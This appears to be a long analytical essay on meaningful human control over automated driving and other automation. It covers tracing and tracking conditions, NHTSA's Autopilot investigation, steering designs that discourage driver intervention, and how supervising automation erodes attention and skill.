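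Giving the responsible person the missing knowledge would repair a split of this kind, and so would making the knowledgeable person accept responsibility. In practice, both may fail to happen. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* reports a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars.

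Some recent versions also let an organisation meet the condition. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on crisis technologies such as robot swarms, requires "at least one responsible human or institution" to understand the system and its own role in the effects. This is attractive because no individual understands every part of a modern system, but it could hide the original problem. If a car company's engineers know that the automation misses stationary vehicles, and its lawyers know that the company may have to answer for crashes, the company as a whole has both kinds of understanding. Unless the engineers and lawyers talk to each other, it is no better placed to prevent harm than the programmers and commanders were.

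*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and change software, proposes a "tracing interview" to find out whether anyone understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The method comes from research on driving, and it can reveal that control works differently in practice than the design documents describe.

### How tracing differs from tracking

A system can respond well to human reasons although nobody suitable understands it, and the reverse is also possible.

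An automated car that stops whenever a pedestrian wants to use a zebra crossing responds well to her reasons. But as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out, people can influence a system without realizing it or knowing what to do when it misbehaves. If the pedestrian doesn't understand the car well enough, and nobody at the manufacturer or the road authority does either, the car meets the tracking condition but fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such systems to a victim of brainwashing, who fails the ownership test.

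The paper on mixed traffic concludes that designers should make sure a system never responds to the reasons of people who are not capable, knowledgeable and aware of their role. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a car should stop for a five-year-old. Letting different people satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions is more sensible, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* leaves this possibility open. The car can respond to the child's reasons as long as someone who understands the car and accepts responsibility for it has arranged for it to do so.

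In the opposite case, an engineer sends a delivery robot along a fixed path through a busy street. She knows that it cannot detect people and that she cannot call it back, and she accepts that she will be to blame if it hits someone. A child steps in front of it and the robot keeps going, although everyone concerned has a reason to want it to stop. The engineer meets the tracing condition, but the robot does not track anybody's reasons to avoid the child. Much like Dan at the wheel, she is responsible for a harm she can no longer prevent.

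This case also counts against measuring only tracing to check whether a system is under meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) notes that one could argue for this approach if Veluwenkamp is right that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. But the robot would pass that check. Tracing may be enough to identify whom to blame, but it does not give anyone control over the robot once it has set off.

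### Scoring the condition step by step

Understanding comes in degrees, so a simple yes or no is often a poor description of how well a system meets the tracing condition. The Delft researchers therefore developed a scoring method that they call an evaluation cascade. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes it, assessors use a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, to rate everyone who might be in control on four aspects:

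1. whether they exert operational control, such as steering and braking;
2. how far a human is involved;
3. how well they can understand and use the system;
4. how well they can understand their moral responsibility for it.

For each of the four aspects, the assessors take the highest score that anyone receives. They work down the list, keeping the lowest of these scores so far as a running score, so the final score is the lowest of the four. In the published example, a car that either a human or the software can drive, the running scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the car received 2 out of 5. The assessors could easily establish who was operating the car, but it was much harder to find anyone who understood its effects or their own responsibility for them.

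Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts on meaningful human control to discuss the cascade in the context of robots that help firefighters. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. The experts objected to setting a pass mark because the scores are subjective, and they preferred to look at the separate scores because the final score loses information. One expert suggested a more objective test of understanding for specific situations, in which the operator predicts what the robot will do and the prediction is checked after the robot performs the task.

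### The Tempe crash

An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, and the crash shows both what the tracing condition can reveal and where the scoring goes wrong. According to the investigators' preliminary report, which Calvert and colleagues use, the vehicle detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision. With 1.3 seconds left, the system determined that it needed to brake, but emergency braking was disabled and the system had no way to alert the operator. The operator was distracted and reacted less than a second before the impact. The automation was working normally.

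Calvert and colleagues examine this crash together with two Tesla crashes and ask who might have met the tracing condition, starting with the people in the driving seats. It is unclear how much training they had, and research on supervision suggests that they could not be expected to stay alert enough to react in time. They were therefore unlikely to appreciate the system's abilities or their own. They should have been able to see that others might blame them for a crash, but this meets only half of the condition.

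The designers have the opposite problem. Calvert and colleagues infer that the designers knew the vehicle's limits, because they required a human to monitor it. But many companies have used disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences, which the researchers take as a sign that designers do not fully see themselves as responsible. The researchers conclude that nobody met the tracing condition and that there was a gap in control. Looking only at who operates the vehicle would not reveal this gap, because the software can always hand control back to the driver, whether or not she is ready.

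The argument about designers is weaker than the one about drivers. A company may write a disclaimer because it understands that people will blame it, in which case it can see its responsibility and is trying to avoid the consequences. The disclaimers also come from cars sold to the public, whereas the Tempe vehicle was Uber's own test car. Finally, the designers may have known that the vehicle needed an attentive human without knowing whether a human could stay attentive in it.

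Calvert and colleagues did not score the crash numerically, but hypothetical scores can show how the cascade would work. Suppose the first two aspects get 5 and 4, as in the published example. Suppose also that the operator gets 2 for understanding the system and 4 for understanding her responsibility, while the developers get 4 and 2. The highest score on each of these last two aspects is 4, so the final score is 4 out of 5, even though nobody has a good understanding of both the vehicle and their responsibility for it.

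The cascade goes wrong here because it takes the best score on each aspect separately, which drops the requirement that one person meet both parts. The programmers and commanders would pass for the same reason. A better method would take each person's lower score on the last two aspects, then the highest of those scores. In the illustration, the operator and the developers would each get 2, so the vehicle's final score would fall to 2. This also supports the experts' advice to look at the separate scores.

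### Whether people can foresee what they are blamed for

Tracing Dan's responsibility back to his drinking works because everybody knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that in many other cases where tracing seems equally suitable, we hold someone responsible for a harm they could not reasonably have foreseen when they made the earlier choice. He thinks we must therefore give up tracing, refine our view of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

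One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who rudely and insensitively tells long-serving employees that they have lost their jobs. Jeff is rude without thinking, and in the example he can no longer control this. At 15 he deliberately made himself into a jerk because he believed it would make him popular with girls. It seems right to blame him for how he treats the employees, but a 15-year-old could not have foreseen that he would one day lay people off.

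Fischer and Tognazzini reply that such a case is a problem only if the person is responsible, lacked control at the time, and had no suitable earlier time at which he could have foreseen the outcome. They argue that none of Vargas's cases meets all three conditions. They doubt that Jeff really lacked control, since we normally assume that even a confirmed jerk can rise above his habits. But even if he did lack control, they think it is enough that at 15 he could have known that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, even though he could not have known that he would lay off these employees on this day.

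Fischer and Tognazzini treat two other cases differently. Paulina, on her first visit to Florida, freezes in terror as an alligator attacks her small son. If she is literally unable to move, they do not consider her responsible. If she is responsible at all, it is because she negligently failed to find out about the local wildlife before the trip. Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his niece into the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He should have known that he might drop her, even though he could not have known that it would happen this time.

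The reply succeeds against these examples, but it does not specify how general the foreseen outcome may be. Any driver can foresee that somebody might get hurt, but that does not make every driver responsible for every accident. Presumably the risk has to be specific enough to give the person a reason to choose differently.

Suppose a driver switches on partial automation on a motorway. Half an hour later her attention has drifted, and she does not notice that the car is about to hit a stationary lorry. If Vargas is right, and she could not have foreseen this when she switched the system on, her responsibility cannot simply trace back to that choice. On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, it is enough if she could have foreseen that the car might miss something while she was not ready to take over, even if she could not have foreseen this particular crash.

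Whether she could have foreseen that depends on what she had a fair chance to learn. Supervising a machine for half an hour has a much less familiar effect than drinking alcohol. A manual that says only that she must always pay attention does not warn her that she may find this very difficult. If she had access to a clear warning and never read it, her position is more like Paulina's in the version where Paulina was negligent.

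The answer may change over time for the driver whose system switches off with a jolt each time she corrects the steering. On her first day with the car, she could not foresee that she would learn to leave the wheel alone. After a month, she may have noticed the habit. If so, she knowingly takes a risk each time she switches the system on, as Ruben does when he throws his niece into the air.

A designer may have made her decisions years before a crash, without knowing who would drive the car or where, so on Vargas's argument it would often be difficult to trace the crash back to her. But if it is enough to foresee the general kind of harm, the designer is often better placed than the driver to do so. With thousands of cars on the road, she can be confident that some drivers will look away, even though she cannot tell which ones.

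In the Tempe case, the developers could have foreseen that, with emergency braking disabled and no alert for the operator, nothing would make the car brake hard for a pedestrian if the operator was looking elsewhere. Particular failures are harder to predict when software has learned its behaviour from data. But a company that releases such software knows that it cannot predict them all, and to that extent it knows the risk it is taking.

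## How a design can discourage control that a person could exercise

With the steering in about two million Teslas, a driver could learn to leave the wheel alone, much like the driver in the fictional example. These cars had Autopilot, a partial driving automation system that combines cruise control, which sets the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot and published its findings in April 2024.

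### What NHTSA found

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compares Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust a Tesla's steering by hand, the wheel resisted, and the attempt switched Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task".

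The agency also reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
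|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched Autosteer off, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and less than two seconds in only eight. Yet in the 135 crashes where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. Drivers crashed even though they had satisfied the checks that Autopilot then used to monitor their engagement.

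NHTSA attributed the crashes to a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and the confidence it invited by doing so much of the driving. It is not clear from the figures how many drivers saw the hazard but held back because the wheel resisted them. A driver may also brake too late because she trusts the car to deal with a lorry, or because she is looking at her phone. Nor can resistance in the wheel explain why so many drivers failed to brake. The finding that the design can discourage drivers from taking control rests on NHTSA's comparison of the cars, and it does not cover how often this happened.

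Tesla had recalled the cars in December 2023. According to the recall notice, as quoted by the news site Teslarati, the remedy would include more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to engage and disengage Autosteer, additional driver checks, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed them. The simpler controls would make Autosteer less of a nuisance to switch back on, but none of these measures concerns the resistance in the wheel.

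On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 further crashes and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for a driver to reverse. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated about 99 per cent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Tesla has since moved away from Autopilot, and in January 2026 it stopped including Autosteer on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reports that buyers who want lane-keeping must now subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable system that the driver still has to watch.

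NHTSA is also investigating that system, and in March 2026 it began an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect that glare or other common conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla notified regulators of 236 crashes involving its driver assistance in July 2026, its highest monthly figure, and that four were fatal. Without knowing the distance driven, we cannot conclude from this that the system has become more dangerous. Tesla redacted its accounts of the fatal crashes, so outsiders cannot learn from them whether the drivers tried to intervene.

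### Four reasons for not intervening

A person may fail to intervene because she lacks the ability, authority or opportunity to do so, or because the design discourages her. For example, a driver may do nothing because a warning comes too late or because the steering wheel resists her, and these two problems need different remedies.

| Why she does not intervene | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
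| No ability: she lacks the skill or the means | A passenger in a car without a steering wheel | Training, or a control she can use |
| No authority: the system or its rules do not let her | A driver whose car disconnects the wheel when she tries to turn it | A change in what the system permits |
| No opportunity: she lacks time or information | A driver whose car warns her just before impact | Earlier and clearer warnings |
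| Discouraging design: she could intervene, but it is hard, costly or seemingly pointless | A driver whose steering meets resistance and switches lane centring off | An easier or less costly way to intervene |

Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin in September 2026, is an example of the first kind. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that it lacks a conventional steering wheel, brake pedal and accelerator. This design removes the passenger's control altogether, and nobody expects her to exercise any.

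Autopilot could discourage drivers from steering in several ways. Resistance made steering harder, and drivers who steered lost Autosteer and had to switch it on again. The name may also have made steering seem pointless, since NHTSA thought "Autopilot" suggested a car that did not need its driver and could lead people to trust it too much. Other manufacturers mostly used words like "assist", which imply that the driver and the automation work together.

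The four reasons can overlap. A stiff steering wheel discourages a strong driver, but a weak driver may be unable to turn it. Long supervision can also weaken a driver's attention until she no longer notices the hazard, so she never gets as far as deciding whether to steer. The distinction still matters because training is the wrong remedy for a driver who sees the cyclist and knows how to steer but has decided that it isn't worth the trouble.

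### Ability, authority and responsibility

The human-factors researcher Frank Flemisch and his colleagues proposed a rule for matching what people answer for with what they can do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt it as part of one of their four properties of systems under such control. The rule is:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The symbols mean that a person should have authority only over tasks she is able to perform, and should be responsible only for tasks over which she has authority. They do not require anyone to measure ability, authority and responsibility on a common scale. Ability here includes perceiving the situation, deciding what to do and doing it, as well as having the necessary tools and time, so a lack of opportunity counts as a lack of ability.

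Many bad designs break the rule. The driver of a highly automated car may have final authority over it but no longer know what is happening on the road, so her authority exceeds her ability. A manager may have the final say on whom to hire and still approve an AI system's recommendations without examining the candidates. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use both cases to argue that giving someone final authority is not enough. If the manager had to answer for a ranking that the software did not let her change, her responsibility would exceed her authority.

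The driver who has learned to leave the wheel alone satisfies the rule. She has the ability because she is alert, knows how to steer and has six seconds. She has the authority because she can override the car if she pushes hard enough. The law makes her responsible for supervising the car, which does not exceed her ability or authority. The rule compares ability, authority and responsibility, but it does not cover how likely she is to act.

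The driver is reluctant to steer around the cyclist, but she is still able to. If somebody offered her 100 euros to steer around the next one, she would do it at once, whereas the offer would not help a driver who had a broken arm or had not seen the cyclist. One could object that discouragement reduces ability, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do warn that people adapt their behaviour to technology in ways that make them less able to keep it within its proper limits. But counting the driver's reluctance as inability would also hide it from the people who have to find it, because a test of her eyesight, reactions and knowledge of the car would detect nothing wrong.

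### Changing the design and keeping the people

Researchers can test whether a design discourages people from intervening by having the same people use a different design. If they then intervene more often when they have good reason to, the first design was discouraging them.

Suppose 200 drivers each use two cars in a simulator for long enough to get used to them. (All numbers in this example are invented.) In the resisting car, the wheel pushes back when the driver steers, and lane centring stays off afterwards. In the yielding car, the wheel gives way and lane centring resumes by itself. Half the drivers start with each car. At some point in each session, the car drifts towards a cyclist who is visible for six seconds.

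| | Steered in time in the yielding car | Did not steer in time in the yielding car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered in time in the resisting car | 115 | 5 | 120 |
| Did not steer in time in the resisting car | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The share of drivers who steer in time rises from 60 per cent in the resisting car to 85 per cent in the yielding car. The 55 drivers who steer in time only in the yielding car matter most, because they have shown they can recognise the danger and avoid it within six seconds. Chance may explain a few of these cases, as well as the 5 drivers who steer in time only in the resisting car. The 25 drivers who fail in both cars may lack skill or attention, or both designs may discourage them from steering.

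A rise in interventions is an improvement only if people intervene for good reasons, so the sessions should also include stretches where the car is steering safely. Suppose 16 drivers steer needlessly on those stretches in the resisting car and 24 in the yielding one. Needless interventions would then have risen by 4 percentage points and necessary ones by 25. If both had risen by 25 points, the new design would have made people steer more without making them better at telling when to. The two kinds of stretch correspond to Nozick's two conditionals: the driver should steer if there were a reason to, and should not steer if there were none.

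The yielding car differs from the resisting one in two ways, and a third car could separate their effects. This car keeps the resistance, but its lane centring resumes by itself after an intervention. Suppose 150 drivers steer in time in this car. Then 30 of the 50 additional interventions come from restoring lane centring automatically, and the other 20 from removing the resistance as well. The 30 are a clear case of discouragement, because what a car does after an intervention can influence the driver only through what she has come to expect, not by changing her strength or the time she had. The 20 are less clear, because a stiff wheel may also slow down a driver who is already trying to turn it.

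If people do not intervene more often with the alternative design, the original may still discourage them, because the alternative may do so just as much. An hour in a simulator may also be too short for a habit that takes a month to form. More interventions may not reduce crashes if people steer too sharply. The test also cannot determine who is to blame. In the example, 120 drivers steered in time despite the resistance, so steering in time was possible, but whether the other 80 have an excuse is a moral question.

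An experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* comes close to this test. Twenty-four drivers used two kinds of steering in a simulator. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, the driver got full authority by turning the wheel hard enough, and the automation gradually returned after the driver eased off. In every automated trial, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

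Drivers reacted sooner and took over more often in haptic shared control. However, the researchers used different signals to detect reactions and takeovers in the two modes, so part of the difference may come from the measurement. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist is a more reliable comparison, and it was somewhat longer in haptic shared control (p = 0.03).

The experiment did not isolate the effect of discouragement, because the two modes differed in many ways. Each driver also spent only about seven minutes in each mode, and the researchers had warned them that the automation might make mistakes. The drivers' comments suggest what to test next. Four said that having to readapt after an abrupt takeover reduced their sense of control, and two complained of forces that opposed what they wanted to do.

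The evidence on Autopilot is further from the test. NHTSA compared different cars with different drivers. The recall changed the software while many of the owners stayed the same, so it could in principle have served as a test. That would require data on how often drivers intervened before and after the update, which crash reports do not contain.

### Whether the tracing condition fails

A successful test would show that the design is at fault, but not which condition of meaningful human control the system fails to meet. The discouraged driver meets the formal version of the tracing condition, which requires only that she understand what her car can do and know that other people may rightly blame her if she lets it hit someone.

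When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the condition, however, they ask for more than understanding. They want somebody who is "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, and they want designers to make sure that people are psychologically capable of their tasks. If these remarks are part of the condition, a car that wears down its driver's motivation fails to meet it. This reading fits the practical purpose of tracing, since a driver who understands the danger and does nothing is little better as a safeguard than one who doesn't understand it.

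But one suitable person is enough to meet the condition. An engineer at the manufacturer may know exactly how the wheel behaves, accept that people will blame her for it, and be keen to fix it in next year's model. The car then meets the condition even if no driver ever touches the wheel. To prevent this, the condition would have to require motivation in the person the system relies on at the time. Drivers can also lack motivation for reasons unrelated to the design. A lazy driver may not bother to steer the yielding car either, and it would be odd to conclude that the car is outside human control whenever such a person drives it.

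Another argument appeals to ownership, the source of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think "strong nudging" can defeat ownership. A nudge changes how people choose without removing any of their options, for example by making one more convenient. The resisting wheel is a nudge. Over several weeks, it gives the driver a habit she never chose. That habit suits the manufacturer if the company would rather she did not interfere.

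The comparison is weak as long as the driver can see how the car is influencing her. She feels the wheel push back, knows that lane centring will switch off, and decides to put up with the car's steering, much as somebody might avoid a shop with a long queue. People often make their own decisions in response to inconvenience. Her ownership of the decision is more doubtful if the influence is hidden. Suppose the manufacturer increased the resistance slightly with each software update because its data showed that drivers then intervened less. A driver who learned of this would have good reason to say that her habit of not intervening was partly the company's doing.

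### Whether the tracking condition fails

The tracking condition comes from the other part of guidance control, which separates recognising a reason from acting on it. The discouraged driver recognises that the cyclist needs more room but does not steer.

Fischer and Ravizza require only that the process lead the agent to act on good reasons in some circumstances. The driver easily meets this requirement, since she would fight the wheel to avoid a child. But the requirement may be too weak. The agoraphobic who stays indoors while somebody in the street needs help would perhaps run outside if her house were on fire. If that one case were enough, she would be responsible for not helping, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use her as an example of someone with an excuse.

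In any case, this standard is for deciding whether a person is responsible, while the tracking condition applies to the whole system of driver and car. A simple model shows what discouragement does to that system. Suppose each reason to steer has a strength between 0 and 10, and the driver steers whenever the strength is greater than the burden of steering. (These numbers are invented too, and real drivers are less consistent.)

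| Reason to steer | Strength | Yielding car (burden 1) | Resisting car (burden 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child is in the road | 10 | She steers | She steers |
| The car will pass a cyclist too closely | 4 | She steers | She does not |
| She would like to be slightly further left | 2 | She steers | She does not |
| A leaf is on the road | 0 | She does not | She does not |

The resisting design leaves her control intact in dramatic cases, but reasons with a strength between 1 and 5 no longer have any effect. How much discouragement is too much therefore depends on which reasons fall in this range. If they are all like her wish to be slightly further left, the car is only annoying. But the cyclist's safety is plainly a relevant reason, and a system that ignores it fails to track the relevant reasons.

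Discouraging the driver from correcting the car is not always a tracking failure. Tracking concerns what the whole system does, so if the automation always leaves the cyclist enough room, it makes no difference that the driver has stopped correcting it. But a Level 2 car needs supervision because its automation is not good enough to be left alone. The driver's corrections are part of how such a car responds to reasons, so a design that suppresses them makes the car respond to fewer reasons.

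A harder objection is that the resisting wheel tracks the reasons of a manufacturer that prefers drivers not to interfere. If tracking concerned motivating reasons, the car might count as under the manufacturer's control. On Veluwenkamp's reading, only normative reasons count. The manufacturer's preference does not outweigh the cyclist's safety, so the car fails the tracking condition. Treating discouragement as a tracking failure therefore depends on accepting something like his reading.

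### A fair opportunity to intervene

A third possibility is to add a condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking and tracing necessary but do not claim that they are sufficient, so this would be consistent with their account. The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin hold that it is fair to blame someone only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. That depends on her capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and on her situation, such as whether someone was threatening her. A corresponding condition for automated systems might be that anyone the system relies on to intervene must have a fair opportunity to do so.

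The 2018 paper already contains a similar idea. It gives users a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make this check "unduly difficult". Designers seem to have the same reason not to make intervening unduly difficult.

The main advantage of this condition is that it compares the burden on the driver with what is at stake. A jolt and the trouble of switching lane centring back on are minor compared with a cyclist's life, so a driver who recognises the danger and does nothing has had a fair opportunity to act and can hardly blame the steering system. If steering by hand made the car brake hard in front of a lorry, the burden would be much greater and she would have a good excuse for not doing it.

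But the driver seldom knows which interventions matter. Suppose she has a slight doubt about the car's steering 500 times in a year, and only one of these cases would end in a crash if she did nothing. To prevent it, she would have to intervene and then restore lane centring all 500 times. Each intervention is a small burden, but 500 are a considerable one, and 499 of them achieve nothing that she can see. She has a better excuse for ignoring a slight doubt than for ignoring a cyclist directly in front of her.

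A system can meet the fair opportunity condition for control and still be dangerous. Perhaps a million drivers could each fairly have been expected to push against the wheel. If the resistance leads one in a hundred not to, that is 10,000 drivers, and blaming them doesn't make the cyclists they meet any safer. Fair opportunity is a standard for judging a person, but a designer has to consider what people will actually do.

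For this reason it seems best to treat discouragement mainly as a tracking failure of the driver and car together, which the design-change test can measure. Fair opportunity can help settle the separate question of how much blame the driver should bear. The remark about motivated people would be a good addition to the tracing condition only if it applied to the person who has to intervene. Those who prefer a third condition could judge most designs similarly, but they would differ over a steering wheel that resists slightly enough to leave each driver a fair opportunity to intervene, yet still discourages many from doing so.

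### Friction that protects people

Many obstacles to human action are useful. A confirmation step gives someone who is about to delete a patient's records a chance to notice a mistake. Flight envelope protection prevents a pilot from giving commands that would take the aircraft outside its operating limits, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest extending the idea to other AI systems.

In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose physical controls that resist use or move out of sight when the system detects that using them would be unsafe. A button that connects a generator to the power grid would become easier to press as the generator synchronized with the grid. The button that lowers a convertible's roof would retract when the car started to move. With some controls, the user could overcome the resistance by applying more force. The design is still a concept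 with early prototypes, and nobody has shown that it works better than ordinary buttons.

The resisting wheel differs from these examples because its design still relied on the person as the safeguard. Nobody relies on a driver to lower the roof at 100 kilometres per hour, so hiding the button does not make the car less safe. The grid operator does rely on somebody to connect the generator, but not while it is out of step. Tesla relied on drivers to steer whenever Autosteer made a mistake, yet the wheel resisted when they did. Goedicke and colleagues also describe the opposite arrangement for a chemical plant. A cover over the emergency stop would open if conditions became unstable, making it easier to stop the plant when it depended more on its operators.

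A control may need friction for one purpose but work better without it for another. If the lightest touch of the wheel cancelled lane centring, drivers would cancel it whenever they shifted their grip. Cancelling it by accident can be dangerous, as shown by the 111 crashes in which drivers apparently switched Autosteer off unintentionally. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver's steering had overridden Autosteer. In these crashes, cruise control was still on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

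Tesla could have made accidental overrides rarer by making the wheel stiffer, but that would have discouraged deliberate steering even more. The other manufacturers' approach avoids much of this conflict because lane centring resumes by itself. A deliberate correction is then little trouble for the driver, and an accidental one is less likely to leave the car without steering for long. NHTSA did not report testing whether this approach prevents crashes, but the approach suggests that resistance was not the only way to guard against accidental overrides.

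Friction is riskiest when it depends on the system's assessment of what is safe, because the system can make errors it does not detect, known as silent failures. If the software misses a motorcyclist, it will classify a swerve around him as a needless departure from the lane, and a steering wheel designed to resist inadvisable movements will resist the swerve. Flight envelope protection has a similar weakness if the aircraft's sensors give false readings. If a person is expected to catch such errors, the resistance has to be light enough to overcome quickly, even when the system has detected nothing wrong.

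## How supervising automation weakens attention, skill and the sense of responsibility

Letting a driver take over with a light touch on the steering wheel protects no one if she doesn't notice that she needs to. When the automation fails without warning, she has to notice the failure herself, and supervising a machine that seldom fails makes people worse at noticing. Because the automation works well, she has little to do, so her attention drifts and she stops practising. When the rare failure comes, she may be less able to handle it than she was when she bought the car.

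### Why better automation can make supervision worse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this sequence in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than ordinary running, yet an operator who only monitors gets no practice. Bainbridge also pointed to research on vigilance, which suggests that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

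Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) extended this analysis to machine learning in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. Their "control problem" is the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or feel too unsure of themselves to contradict it. This happens partly because the system may be too fast or complex to follow, and partly because people who supervise it get bored, let their skills go out of date and come to trust it. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, special circumstances aside, nobody should use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task.

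Simple arithmetic shows how an improvement can backfire. The number of errors that nobody catches equals the number the automation makes multiplied by the share its supervisor misses. (These figures are invented.)

| Automation | Errors in a year | Share the supervisor misses | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Good | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Excellent | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

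The good system makes a fifth as many errors as the mediocre one, but its supervisor misses ten times as large a share of them, so twice as many errors get through. The excellent system is the safest of the three even though its supervisor is nearly useless. Better automation therefore makes the combination of person and machine more dangerous only if people's performance deteriorates faster than the machine's improves, and how much people's performance deteriorates has to be measured by experiment.

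### Attention and expectation

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on drivers. On a test track, 106 drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed into the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duties did not prevent these crashes.

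Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. They conclude that engagement in driving depends largely on understanding the need to act, not just on where the driver's eyes and hands are. A driver might reasonably decide to run over a bag, so the collisions with the stationary car are more troubling. In terms of guidance control, these drivers registered the object but did not see it as a reason for *them* to act.

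A later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is consistent with this. Most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving manually. With partial automation, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision, but they were not consistently slower to look at the hazard. First glances differed significantly in only one event, and the researchers suspected that this difference was due to chance. Much of the delay therefore seems to arise between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

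*Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises earlier evidence that drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars spread their gaze more widely, look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at areas that matter for safety. An eye-tracking camera can address this problem, but it cannot detect whether a driver expects the car to brake for her.

Interviews with Tesla owners suggest how such expectations can persist after the car does something unexpected. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the transcripts for passages in which owners discussed both the car's driving and how safe they felt. In 50 of these passages, the car had not done what the driver wanted. The driver felt unsafe in 37 but safe in the other 13.

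Some of these drivers had good reason to feel safe, because they kept a foot ready and could quickly take over. Others trusted the car even when its behaviour seemed odd. One noticed that it used its indicators differently from human drivers and took this as a sign that it drove better. Another doubted that the car had chosen a faster lane, then found ten seconds later that it had. Each time an odd decision turns out well, the driver has less reason to act on her next doubt. These passages come from enthusiastic users, and their number does not indicate how common this is, but they show how a driver can come to see intervening as pointless.

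### Skill

Lost skill can be measured more clearly in colonoscopy than in driving. Doctors who examine the bowel look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such a tool perform without it.

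Researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The date of an examination then determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for 28 years on average. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The introduction of AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

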